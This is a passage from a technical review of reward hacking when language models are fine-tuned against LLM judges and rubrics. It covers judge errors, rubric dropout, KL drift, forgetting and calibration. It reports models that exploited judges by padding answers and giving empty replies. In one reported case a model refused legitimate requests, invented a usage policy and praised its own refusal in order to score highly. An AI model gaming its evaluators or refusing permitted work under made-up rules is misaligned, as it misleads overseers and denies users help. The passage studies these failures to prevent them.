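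A rubric instead splits the grade into criteria, each with a weight $w_k$. The judge decides whether an answer satisfies criterion $k$ ($s_k=1$) or not ($s_k=0$), and the reward is the weighted share satisfied:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from its training data for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, an arm injury. One criterion requires the correct age range, a second requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and a third requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If these three had weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer with the wrong age could still earn half the reward by including the list and the phrase.

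Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division removes the scale of the scores, so $\beta$ is measured in standard deviations per nat. When the answers in a group have become nearly alike, a difference on one trivial criterion can therefore count for as much as a large difference in quality did earlier in training. A fixed $\beta$ also penalises each nat by fewer judge points as the spread of scores shrinks.

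### What these judges get wrong

A reward model is trained to imitate people's choices, while a prompted judge is another language model that relies on its own understanding of the instructions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that the judge's reward inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

Rubric judges mostly err by giving credit too easily. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three much stronger models. The table gives each type of error as a share of all verdicts.

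| Judge | Undue credit, medical | Credit wrongly refused, medical | Undue credit, science | Credit wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Optimisation exploits the errors in which a judge gives undue credit. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 such errors from their training runs. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited a claim or a supporting reason that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. These shares barely changed during training or between a weak judge and a strong one, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

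Judges also reward style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, praising its conventional names, while a human expert gave it 1. In another case, an automatic optimiser rewrote an assistant's instructions so that every explanation began with words the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant became no better at finding defects.

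A judge that compares two answers side by side may favour whichever comes first. This bias mostly adds noise, because the model being tuned doesn't control where its answer appears, and judging each pair in both orders removes most of it. But the model can learn to exploit biases about length, tone and format, which it does control.

The amount of training it takes before a model exploits a judge's bias varies a lot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a rubric judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, reports that models exploited six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to start exploiting biases that were less closely tied to the task. A short run that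 shows no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will be safe.

### The peak under a rubric

Yang and colleagues followed this process on medical and scientific questions. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on new questions with different rubrics. Physicians had written the medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers, and Claude's grades served as the gold score. Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for periodic tests but not for training.

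On the medical questions, both scores of the largest model rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600, a far larger drop than on the medical questions. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% (medical) and 95% (science) late in the runs, so it did not reveal the decline.

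A constant bias towards strictness or leniency in the gold judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make it fall. Yang and colleagues concede that the judge's errors might change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the length limit. This suggests that quality really fell, although no person rated the answers.

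Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with the same training judge and a different 7-billion-parameter model. Both teams are mainly from Scale AI and use the same collection of rubrics, so this is only partly independent confirmation. Among criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three members of a stronger panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and by step 450 had lost a quarter of its gain.

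The 39% is high, given that only 10% of the same judge's medical verdicts on the untuned model's answers were undue credits. The judge's errors are concentrated among the credits that training adds, so its average accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how much of the next improvement will be real. The medical result barely changed when the tuned models had 14 and 32 billion parameters.

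### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because the same shortcut raises the reward at every step. Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the criteria before computing each reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and the selection changes at the next step. At least three criteria remain, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

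To see why this might help, write $\delta_k$ for an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus its group's average verdict. The answer's lead over its group is then $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$,

$$\text{mean lead}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. With $f=0.5$, both have a mean lead of 1.5 points, but the variance is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The first answer loses its whole lead half the time, while the second loses it one time in eight. The model should therefore learn broad improvements more reliably than shortcuts that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this as intuition because the formula describes rewards before GRPO divides them by the group's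 standard deviation.

The table gives the highest gold score in each run and the average from step 400 to step 600.

| Model and subject | Peak, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Peak, 50% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
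| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but barely changed the peak. In every row, a developer who stopped at the peak with the full rubric would have done better than one who used dropout and kept training. The peak is the best of about 30 noisy tests, so it slightly overstates the model's true performance. Finding it requires a gold judge, but periodic tests with one were affordable here. Dropout is more useful when a developer cannot measure gold scores or might stop too late. It does not make indefinite training safe, because the largest model's scientific score still fell 16 points from its peak.

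Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave late medical scores of 28.5 to 30.1, compared with 28.2 for the full rubric, while dropping 60% gave 27.7. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. This lowered the late score to 27.0, perhaps because it increased the reward for the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

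Random dropout often drops a criterion but keeps a near-duplicate. If three criteria require the same thing, dropping each independently with probability one half drops all three only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout raised the late gold score further in all six combinations of size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

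Most of these experiments had one run per condition, so small gains may be due to chance. In the one case with repeats, the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout scored 26.2 in its first medical run and 23.1 in its second, against 23.2 for the full rubric, so the gain in the table disappeared in the second run. The 2.8-point advantage of block dropout comes from the same model's second runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point. The scientific gain of 7 points at 8 billion parameters is harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has repeated that experiment.

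### A reward with no safe strength

In the experiments with rubrics, moderate optimisation helped before further training did harm. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead used a reward that fails from the start. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored correctness. The formula is simpler than any language-model judge, but it isolates the features that such judges tend to overrate.

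Over 476 steps with $\beta=0.02$, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. But accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, because the share of replies that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%.

This collapse barely showed in the true reward, because a missing answer scores zero and guessing scores about zero on average. Before training, the model answered 90% of questions and got 55.6% of those right, for a true reward of $0.9\times(0.556-0.444)=0.10$. Afterwards it answered 10.9% and got 65.7% of those right, for $0.109\times(0.657-0.343)=0.03$. A developer who watched only this measure would have concluded that training had little effect, when it had made the model almost useless for the task.

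Part of the collapse comes from the set-up. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, but generation stopped at 256 tokens and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so many replies may have been cut off before they reached it. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher limit, so they can't tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The experiment used a single random seed.

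No tested strength helped. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, when the logged drift was only 0.007 nats. That much drift over a whole answer could lower accuracy by at most 6 points, so the figure is probably an average per token, or else much of the drop is sampling noise. A larger $\beta$ would only have slowed the decline. Sahoo and Shenk instead suggest changing the reward, for example by rewarding correctness, penalising replies without an answer, or asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length.

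### When training and evaluation share a judge

Developers often use one judge both to train a model and to report its win rate. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues used this arrangement to test whether choosing informative pairs of answers for labelling works better than choosing pairs at random, and found that it mostly did not. They trained small models with DPO on freshly generated answers for 625 steps. The same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate against the reference model. They also tested the models on seven standard benchmarks, which none of the judges scored.

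DeBERTa, a small and fairly old reward model, was the weak judge. Oh and colleagues report that training for harmlessness against it often gave win rates above 0.9 along with benchmark losses of more than 10%. Their averages over three runs make this pattern look less regular:

| Tuned model, pairs chosen at random | Judge | Win rate | Change on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 0.74 ± 0.39 | −11.5 ± 16.0 |
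| Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 0.79 ± 0.32 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeBERTa | 0.98 ± 0.01 | −5.3 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork (a stronger reward model) | 0.61 ± 0.03 | +1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.85 ± 0.01 | +0.5 ± 0.3 |

The two average losses above 10% come from runs that differed greatly. For Llama, the mean and spread imply that one of the three runs had a win rate of only about 0.29, so the judge may well have marked down the worst failure. The Qwen result is clearer evidence because its win rate was almost perfect in every run while its benchmark results got worse.

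Stronger judges avoided these losses, but a lower win rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is better. Each judge scored a model trained on that judge's verdicts, so win rates from different judges aren't comparable. Oh and colleagues report win rates of 50% to 60% for stronger judges, but that range describes only Skywork with Qwen. Skywork gave 73% to 77% with the other two models, and GPT-5-mini gave 65% to 86% across all three.

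A shared judge can be badly misleading. In one run, a Gemma model was trained against Beaver, a reward model for safety, and its average reply shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet the judge still preferred this model more than 70% of the time, possibly because an empty reply can't be harmful. Reading a few replies would have revealed the problem by step 300.

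Replacing the training judge with a related one for evaluation may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its grades. Some of the smaller judges gave a grade immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's reasoning. The two types agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues then trained models against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, without the drift penalty because it had not improved results.

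With the judges that graded without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. Models trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, but an 8-billion-parameter model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, gave these responses high scores. On Arena-Hard, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models.

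The small judge had apparently learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the gold score could not reveal the exploit. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it also comes from OpenAI and may share some of the same weaknesses. The judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulative answers, which Liu and colleagues had added because earlier models had produced similar exploits. In this experiment, a developer who waited for the gold score to fall would have kept training a model that refused legitimate requests. Evaluation therefore also needs correctness tests or people to read the answers.

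### Can developers simply improve the judge?

Results improved when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their experiment with a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. It agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, compared with 83% (medical) and 76% (science) for GPT-4o-mini. The panel rejected only 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316, compared with a peak of 0.293 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

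But if a rubric leaves out important qualities, scores can keep rising while those qualities get worse, even when the judge applies the rubric well. In *Checking the Checkers*, strong models that compared the answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untuned model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Tuning had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including a piece of information, and few penalised padding or false additions. These comparisons also relied on language models, so they don't establish what patients or doctors would prefer.

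Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They sample answers from the tuned model while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely the same answers are when it can't. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. Within each of four runs, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A margin of 100 steps is still wide when the best HealthBench score comes at step 200. The signal also follows success on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

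Rewriting a judge's instructions is cheaper than using a stronger model, but it may achieve little. Wahi wanted a judge to match reference scores for the quality of 54 code directories. Over four rounds, he tightened the definitions, capped the score for known defects and asked the judge to verify its reasoning, but exact agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. He then left the criteria alone and required the judge to write its explanation before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. He suggests that a judge that gives the score first may then only justify it.

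The sample is too small to prove that the order of the output matters more than the rubric. Each of the 54 directories accounts for 1.9 percentage points, so the final judge matched three more directories than the original one. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the rest. Wahi tested new instructions rather than a more capable judge, so his result does not contradict that of Mahmoud and colleagues.

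A developer can also overfit a judge while refining it. Wahi's judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories he used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set with the same instructions. A judge that seems much better after revision therefore needs testing on answers not used to revise it before anyone optimises a model more strongly against it.

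## What drift from the reference model costs

Even with a perfect judge, a model that moves away from the reference model can forget older skills, give less varied answers, or become confident when it is wrong. Developers usually try to prevent all of these at once by limiting the drift $D$. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Drift separates gentle training methods from destructive ones fairly well, but it poorly predicts how much a particular model has lost. Its value also depends on how the developer measures it.

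### Units, directions and estimators

The drift of a whole answer is the sum of the drift at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 200-token answer and 20 nats over 2,000 tokens. A budget of 10 nats per answer would allow a model that writes the shorter answers and rule out one that writes the longer answers, although both drift equally per token on average. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on whether drift is summed or averaged. If one program applies $\beta$ to the total drift of a 200-token answer and another applies the same $\beta$ to the average per token, the second penalty is 200 times weaker.

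Direction matters too. $D$ averages over the tuned model's answers, and researchers call it the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Forward KL is most sensitive to answers the model has stopped giving, while $D$ is most sensitive to answers it has started giving. If the reference model has two equally likely answers and the tuned model never gives the second, $D$ is only 0.69 nats but the forward KL is infinite. If instead one in a hundred of the tuned model's answers is something the reference model would produce once in a trillion attempts, $D$ is 0.22 nats and the forward KL is 0.01. Research on forgetting mostly reports forward KL, so its figures can't be converted into values of $D$.

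Training programs estimate drift from the tokens that the model samples. Let $\alpha$ be a sampled token's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the three common estimators:

$$k_1=\log\alpha,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\alpha)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac1\alpha+\log\alpha-1.$$

If the reference model gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 50% and the tuned model gives them 60% and 40%, the true drift at that position is 0.0201 nats.

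| Estimator | Value for the first token | Value for the second token | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0.199 |
| $k_2$ | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 | 0.004 |
| $k_3$ | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 | 0.005 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ are both right on average, but $k_1$'s noise on a single token is ten times the drift itself. $k_3$ is popular because it is far steadier, but it does badly when the tuned model has almost stopped producing a token. If the second token's probability falls from 50% to 0.01%, the true drift is 0.69 nats. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of missing that token, in which case $k_3$ gives 0.19. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends replacing the sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average over all possible next tokens. This is never noisier than $k_1$, and it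 made RLHF runs more stable.

Estimators that give the same value for the drift can still train a model differently. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO adds $k_3$ to the loss, while RLOO and Reinforce++ subtract $k_1$ from the reward. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) points out that the average gradient of $k_3$ is that of the forward KL divergence, not the reverse, so GRPO in effect penalises the forward KL. Putting $k_1$ in the loss is worse, because its gradient averages to zero over the model's own samples and so does nothing, on average, to limit drift. In that paper's test of this setup, the drift estimate fell far below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and training collapsed. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that none of the usual ways of using these estimators gives an unbiased gradient when the model trains on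 answers written by an earlier version of itself.

A published $\beta$ of 0.1 could be a penalty on $D$, a penalty on the forward KL, or almost no penalty. To copy it, a developer needs to know the KL estimator, where it enters the training, whether the program sums or averages over tokens, and the scale of the scores. To copy a drift budget, they need to know the answer length, the direction of the KL, and the prompts used to measure it.

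### Forgetting earlier abilities

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best-known evidence that drift predicts forgetting. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. Some copies learned by imitating correct answers from another source (supervised fine-tuning), and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no drift penalty. The researchers then tested dozens of versions on six unrelated benchmarks. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills, while supervised models with the same accuracy on the new task lost much more.

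Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict this loss whatever the training method, and settled on the forward KL on the new task's prompts. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives its $R^2$ as 0.96, which would mean KL explains 96% of the variation in forgetting. That figure comes from a three-layer image classifier trained to tell odd digits from even ones while the experimenters tracked its accuracy on pictures of clothing. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. In the classifier, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL ($R^2$ of 0.93), while measures of how far the weights had moved had $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58.

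Reinforcement learning may stay close to the reference model because it tends towards the nearest model that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to this model under idealised conditions with a right-or-wrong reward. If the reference model is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the nearest model that is always right keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. Its drift is $-\log p$, or 1.4 nats if $p$ is 25%. Supervised training moves towards somebody else's answers, which may be much further away. In the classifier experiment, a model trained with supervision on labels chosen to keep the KL as small as possible forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so how much a model forgets seems to depend on where it ends up.

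*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but a weaker link between drift and lost accuracy on other tasks. The correlation between forward KL and that loss was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. The table gives some of the paper's results for two small models trained on either MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

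| Model and new task | Training | Forward KL (nats) | Accuracy lost on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 (a gain) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | imitating its own correct answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
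| Llama 1B, Countdown | imitating a larger model | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |

Reinforcement learning caused the least drift and the least forgetting in both models, on all three tasks they learned. But of the two kinds of imitation, the one that caused more drift caused less forgetting in four of the six cases. Some of this may be noise, since Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples. Noise is hard to accept as an explanation for the whole table, though, because one model moved 70.6 nats without any loss and another lost 14 points after moving 3.0 nats.

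Chen and colleagues also removed the drift penalty from reinforcement learning, reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to zero. The balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They credit the protection against forgetting mainly to training on the model's own fresh answers. In their simulations, even this training failed to prevent forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

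These experiments rewarded correct answers, so they may understate the damage from optimising against a flawed judge. In Oh and colleagues' DPO experiments, a Qwen model lost about 5 points on standard benchmarks after training on its own fresh answers against a weak judge.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the link in a different setting. They taught models new facts from synthetic news stories or biomedical documents and compared KL on those documents with lost skill in maths and instruction-following. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each was based on six versions of a model, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. The results therefore do not support the law that Shenfeld and colleagues propose, but they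 are too weak to refute it.

A drift penalty with $\beta=0.1$ was also unreliable in these experiments. After training on the news stories, one Qwen model's maths score fell from 37 to 24 without the penalty, but only to 36 with it. A larger Qwen model's score fell from 50 to 24 without the penalty and to 28 with it.

The choice of prompts may explain some of this. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL measured on the *old* task's prompts limits forgetting. By a standard inequality, accuracy can fall by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the drift over whole answers to those prompts. That allows a loss of 10 points at 0.02 nats and 50 points at 0.5 nats, so the guarantee is useful only for very small drifts. A penalty on the new task's prompts gives this protection only if the two sets of prompts are similar.

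### Less varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that models tuned with RLHF gave less varied answers than models trained only on examples. They described this as a trade-off, because the RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better. They compared training methods, so their result doesn't show how much variety is lost per nat of drift from the reference model.

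A model can lose most of its variety with little drift from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has ten equally good jokes as answers, each with a 10% probability, and the judge scores one of them half a point above the others. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponential tilt multiplies that joke's weight by $e^5$, or 148, and the model tells it 94% of the time. The drift is 2.0 nats, far less than the 14 to 18 nats at which people still liked the tuned summaries. Even a model that collapses from 1,000 equally likely answers to a single one drifts only 6.9 nats. A drift limit loose enough to allow useful learning may therefore do little to protect variety.

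Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model should stop giving bad answers, so it is better to measure variety among the good ones. Optimisation against a judge is only one possible cause of the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety in next-token predictions and in whole answers after each stage of a typical training process. The supervised and reward-based stages affected these two kinds of variety differently, so a developer who compares only the finished model with the pre-trained one can't tell which stage caused the loss.

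*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the loss of diversity in training with automatically checked answers and treats it as a result of training too long. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) also examines steerability, meaning whether a prompt can still lead the model to take a different perspective. A model that gives one answer by default might do no harm if users can easily get the others by asking.

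### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues note that pre-trained models often have this property and that RLHF models may lose it. Even an accurate judge can cause the loss. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 70% and the other 30%, and the judge scores each answer by its chance of being correct. At $\beta=0.1$, the tilt raises the first answer's probability to 99%. The model's sampled answers are now right 70% of the time instead of 58%, but its probabilities are badly overconfident, even though its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.32 nats. The overconfidence matters if anybody uses the probabilities, for example to decide which answers a person should review.

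In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) looked for this kind of damage in a model with 8 billion parameters. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident language. Training lasted 750 steps at $\beta=0.1$. Sahoo then used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to compare the result with the untuned model and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and the maximum calibration error is the largest of these gaps.

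| Model | Expected calibration error | Maximum error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The expected error rose by 0.006, which is not the collapse that the paper's title describes. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time if training had no effect ($p=0.38$). Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not significant and suggests that the model resisted the training, since it corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training.

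Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's probabilities afterwards. The corrected error was 0.060 for the untuned model, 0.042 for the model trained to agree and 0.037 for the one trained on correct answers. Sahoo reads the difference between the two trained models as a sign of lasting damage, but the comparison doesn't support that reading, because the untuned model's error was higher than both. The experiment covers one model and one short run. It shows that an openly sycophantic reward need not ruin calibration quickly, but it doesn't show what longer training would do.

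### When $D$ misjudges the damage

Some changes raise $D$ without doing harm. Suppose a tuned model begins every answer with a polite phrase that the reference model used once in 22,000 answers, then continues exactly as the reference model would. Its drift is 10 nats. In a real case, a model tuned with the pessimistic judge of Xu and colleagues wrote good summaries after drifting 114 nats.

Serious harm can also occur when $D$ is small, because $D$ is an average over prompts. If a model changes by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. Those few prompts could be about drug doses. A limit on the average would not prevent this, but a developer who checked the drift on each prompt might notice it.

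A limit on $D$ also protects any faults the reference model has. Removing a fault entirely takes at least $-\log p$ nats, where $p$ is the fraction of the reference model's answers without the fault. That minimum is about 0.01 nats for a fault in 1% of answers and 4.6 nats for one in 99%, so the penalty is highest for the reference model's most frequent faults.

A single drift figure for Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Padmanabhan and colleagues trained, would combine a recovery and a loss. Before their training, it scored 47.4 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, while its pre-trained version had scored 56.5, so earlier tuning seems to have reduced this ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated news stories raised its BBH score to 53.9 but lowered its score for following instructions from 85.5 to 75.5.

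### Limiting lost ability directly

Padmanabhan and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing their final models. They trained versions at different learning rates, discarded any that had lost more than about 5 points in instruction-following, maths or coding, and kept the one that had learned the most new facts. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned version with the best score on new facts reached 40.9, but its maths score fell from 49.9 to 24.5. With the cap on losses, the score on new facts was 36.3 and the maths score 45.2. The developer can see that the cap gives up 4.6 points on new facts to save about 21 points in maths, which a budget in nats would not show.

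A cap like this needs enough test questions. The coding test in these experiments has 164 problems, so a score near 79% has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a loss of 5 points is not much larger than the sampling error. About 1,700 questions would reduce the standard error to 1 point. Testing both models on the same questions also helps. The developer should then check the chosen model on questions that were not used to choose it.

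A developer who can name the abilities that matter and test them at several points in training should set the limit on loss of those abilities, including variety and calibration if users depend on them. Exceeding the limit doesn't always call for weaker optimisation. OpenAI, for example, mixed ordinary pre-training text into InstructGPT's training to repair losses on standard benchmarks.

$D$ is still useful as a warning that abilities nobody has thought to test may have been damaged. Lambert says practitioners watch the drift curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. For this purpose, the developer should measure drift on a broad set of ordinary prompts, look at the worst prompts as well as the average, and compare only runs that use the same estimator and similar answer lengths. An unexpected jump is a reason to read the answers and run more tests.

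## Forecasting the human gain before optimising

Developers can measure forgetting only after tuning a model, but they can estimate the gain beforehand. The exponential tilt only reweights answers that the reference model already gives, so in principle a sample of those answers, with the judge's scores and some human ratings, is enough to predict the gain. In practice, such forecasts work for very gentle optimisation and become unreliable well below the 14 to 18 nats at which people still liked the tuned summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

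### Two exact identities

Under the tilt, the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio is $r/\beta-\log Z$. Averaging this over the tuned model's answers gives the drift $D$, and averaging it over the reference model's answers gives minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $\log Z$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]=\beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\bigr].$$

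The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves this identity for any distribution of scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$.

A second identity covers everything other than the judge's score. Write $w=e^{r/\beta}/Z$ for the factor by which the tilt multiplies an answer's probability. Its average over the reference model's answers is 1, so for any quantity $b$, including true benefit,

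$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[b]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[b]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(b,\,w).$$

The example with three answers from the start can confirm both. At $\beta=0.5$, $Z$ is 3.39 and the factors are as follows.

| Answer | Reference probability | Judge score | True benefit | Factor $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.295 |
| B | 29% | 1 | 1 | 2.180 |
| C | 1% | 2 | −1 | 16.11 |

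The KL divergence is 0.689 nats in one direction and 0.600 in the other. Half of their sum is 0.64, which matches the rise in the mean score from 0.31 to 0.95. The average of $b\times w$ is $0.29\times2.180-0.01\times16.11=0.47$, and subtracting the reference model's mean benefit of 0.28 gives a gain in true benefit of 0.19. Both calculations use only the reference model's probabilities, so neither requires a tuned model.

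### What a sample can and cannot predict

A real model has too many possible answers to list, so the developer draws $n$ of them and computes

$$\widehat{\text{gain}}=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}}-\frac1n\sum_i b_i.$$

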